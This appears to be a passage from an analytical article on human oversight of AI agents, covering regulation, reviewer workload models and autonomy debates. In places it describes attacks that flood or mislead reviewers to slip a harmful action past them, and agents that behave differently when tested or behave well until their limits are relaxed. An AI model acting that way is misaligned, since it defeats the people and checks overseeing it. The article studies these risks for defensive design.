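Article 14 requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A reviewer who knows about this tendency can still approve a dangerous command. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for oversight, but neither article sets a minimum.

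These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Leaseurope, a European leasing industry association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any limits the user has set. In May, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It calls for people to approve high-impact actions in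 advance, and for designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Singapore's framework | Six agencies' guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Overseers can understand the system and have the necessary competence and training | Reviewers know common failures and the subject of the work | Organisations teach staff about AI |
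| Authority to stop | Overseers can override, reverse or halt the system | Reviewers can reject or edit proposals; the system refuses by default if nobody can be reached | People can interrupt the agent; high-impact actions wait for approval |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but companies track response times | No minimum |
| Binding? | Yes, for high-risk systems, once the duties apply | No | No |

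All three cover what a reviewer should be able to do in more detail than how many decisions one person can handle. The agencies recommend approval checkpoints for system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress" (data leaving the network). Almost every step a web agent takes sends data out, so applying the egress recommendation literally would produce constant prompts, which people stop reading.

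IMDA comes closest to addressing workload. It treats very fast responses and a low rate of rejected or modified actions as possible signs of rubber-stamping, but a good agent can produce both because it gives its reviewer little to reject. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the others', but if most reviewers approve out of habit, the unusual one may be the only one paying attention. A company could learn more by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic's vendor did with its testers, and counting how often reviewers refuse it.

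Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, shows how hard it is to decide when an agent should ask for approval. By default, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission for a shell command can be permanent for a project or command, even though shell commands can do more damage than most edits. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again when a previously approved command looks suspicious. It also explains complex commands in plain language, which helps only if the explanation is accurate.

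### Twenty careful reviews for 300 actions

Suppose an office agent proposes 300 actions in an eight-hour day, and a careful check of each takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take 50 hours of work. If each reviewer has time for 20 checks a day, the company would need 15 reviewers.

The comparison below uses invented but explicit assumptions:

- The actions belong to ten tasks, each with a written plan. Reading a plan takes as long as checking one action.
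- Fifteen of the 300 actions are irreversible.
- Six actions are harmful, and three of these are irreversible.
- Two harmful actions are already visible in the plans, three depart from a plan, and one looks like a normal part of its plan.
- Software flags ten departures from the plans, including all three harmful ones.
- The reviewer recognises 80% of the harmful actions they examine or see in a plan. Reviews happen before actions run, and anything not reviewed goes ahead.

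| Method | What the reviewer examines | Harmful actions examined | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 20 of the 300 actions | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Irreversible actions only | All 15 irreversible actions | 3 | 2.4 |
| Plans and exceptions | Ten plans and ten flagged departures | 5 | 4.0 |

Random sampling stops about one harmful action every three days, so it's a poor way to prevent harm. But it gives every action the same chance of review, so it can catch kinds of harm nobody thought to flag. Over 20 working days, the reviewer would examine 400 actions, about eight of them harmful, which is enough to estimate roughly how often the agent's actions are harmful.

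Reviewing only irreversible actions leaves the reviewer time for five other checks. But how well this works depends on how many actions count as irreversible. IMDA counts payments and sent messages, and an office agent may send many messages. If 60 actions were irreversible and the number of harmful ones stayed the same, the reviewer could examine only a third of them and would stop only 0.8 harmful actions a day.

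Reviewing plans and exceptions stops the largest number of harmful actions here, but it may not prevent the most damage. If half of the four it stops are irreversible, it prevents two irreversible harms and two reversible ones. Reviewing irreversible actions prevents 2.4 irreversible harms and no reversible ones. The two methods prevent equal damage if an irreversible harm does five times as much damage as a reversible one, and reviewing irreversible actions is better if it does more than that.

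The plan method also depends heavily on the software that flags departures. If the software flagged 40 actions instead of ten, the reviewer could check only a quarter of them and would stop about 2.2 harmful actions. If an attacker got all three harmful departures past the software, the reviewer would stop 1.6. Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. If an attacker caused 90 harmless alerts alongside one for a harmful action, a reviewer who could check only ten of the 91 would have an 11% chance of examining the harmful one.

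IMDA's default would refuse unreviewed exceptions, which would prevent that harm but delay work. If 40 actions were flagged each day, 30 would be blocked, about 28 of them legitimate.

Fixed limits can free some of the reviewer's time. Suppose seven of the 15 irreversible actions are small payments to saved suppliers, which a spending rule can handle, and the harness refuses any departure from a plan. The reviewer can then read all ten plans, check the other eight irreversible actions, and use the last two checks for random samples. The approval counts that Kolluri and colleagues propose would measure how much work such rules save, but not how carefully people do the remaining reviews.

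### Can an agent earn more freedom?

The six agencies recommend graduated autonomy, in which companies expand an agent's access in stages and reduce it after failures. People usually treat new employees the same way. An agent's record is useful evidence, but companies need more of it than they might expect.

As a rule of thumb, a reviewer who checks *n* randomly chosen actions and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 actions, the reviewer would therefore need 3,000 checks without a failure, which takes 150 working days at 20 checks a day. The other 280 daily actions don't count, because nobody has checked whether they were harmless. A new model version might well arrive before then, and it could behave differently.

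Even a long record is weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks, because the rule relies on future actions resembling past ones. A travel assistant might make 3,000 correct bookings without ever receiving a hostile email. An attacker would choose the kind of message that its record doesn't cover. The defences that Nasr and colleagues retested had good records, and the criminals who copied agent skills deliberately built up a good record.

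The agencies warn that an agent may behave differently when it detects a test. A misaligned agent might also behave well until its limits are relaxed. The Singapore Consensus's companion report acknowledges that its controls don't address agents that work as designed but pursue misaligned goals.

A good record therefore justifies more freedom only for similar actions under similar conditions. If an invoice agent has made correct payments for months, a company might let it pay known suppliers up to €600 without approval. The company should still require a check when an invoice has a new account number. The agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected, which is faster than waiting for a person to decide to restrict them.

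### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Safety concerns them most. The most autonomous agent on their scale can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. They want developers to keep some human control instead of building such systems.

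Their historical example is from 1980, when American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing several warning systems. This is good evidence for human judgement under the right conditions, since those people had independent information, a strong reason to doubt the computers and the authority to act on that doubt. Someone approving an agent's shell command usually has only the text that the agent supplied, and little time to investigate it.

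The argument also depends on what "fully autonomous" means. If it means running code without approval, the argument applies to products in everyday use, such as Codex and Claude Code. Both write and run code, often without approval of each command, but they can do so inside a sandbox. Most advocates of automatic limits would agree with the argument if the term means agents that can go beyond any fixed limit.

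More autonomy increases risk if everything else stays the same, but other factors often change too. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from the capacity to act, which implies that an unwatched crawler that can only fetch public pages may be safer than an agent that has access to a company's bank account and a tired person approving its actions.

The opposing view is that having a person approve each action gives false assurance, so software should enforce the limits. The tester study, in which most people approved a dangerous command, supports the point about false assurance. Microsoft argued in a submission to US standards officials that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. IMDA prefers fixed rules to instructions in a prompt, especially for higher-risk actions. For example, it would remove an agent's access to a tool rather than tell the agent not to use it.

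Experts also support better limits. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank areas of work in AI security, and permission frameworks for agents came third in importance. One author co-founded a company that sells agent oversight tools. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. The ranking shows what these experts want people to work on, but it isn't evidence that existing frameworks are effective.

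Automatic limits have a different weakness, because someone has to foresee which actions to prohibit, such as the invoice agent's contract renewal. In the gym case, the best place for a limit was the gym's booking system, which should have refused both the early bookings and one customer's attempt to remove another. Asking the user for approval might not have helped the person on the waiting list, since the user wanted the class.

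The two sides therefore agree more on practical design than their positions suggest. Software can reliably enforce a rule that someone has already written, such as a payment limit. A person is more useful when a decision requires a value judgement or creates a new commitment, provided they have enough information to refuse. The two sides still disagree about agents whose limits nobody can specify well, such as a general assistant with wide access. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is strongest for these agents, because neither a fixed rule nor a reviewer with only seconds to decide would reliably catch a mistake.

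### When the reviewer takes the blame

A company could assign one person to approve all 300 actions, even though that person could examine only 20 carefully. If something went wrong, the company could then cite the 300 approvals as evidence that a person was in charge.

*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if a high-risk system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the developer's instructions will matter. An overloaded reviewer who had promised to check every action would be in a weak position. But Article 26 of the Act requires the organisation using the system to provide competent, trained and supported overseers, so the reviewer could argue that the organisation had failed in that duty. Courts haven't tested this argument because the provisions don't yet apply.

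The agencies sensibly tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but naming a person doesn't give them any control over the agent. To judge whether a review was real, an investigator could ask what information the reviewer had, how long they had to decide, whether refusing would have stopped the action, and whether their employer penalised them for delays. Some of this can be checked in the approval log. If it shows that one person made 300 approvals in eight hours, they spent at most 96 seconds on each on average, and whoever assigned that workload is responsible for it.
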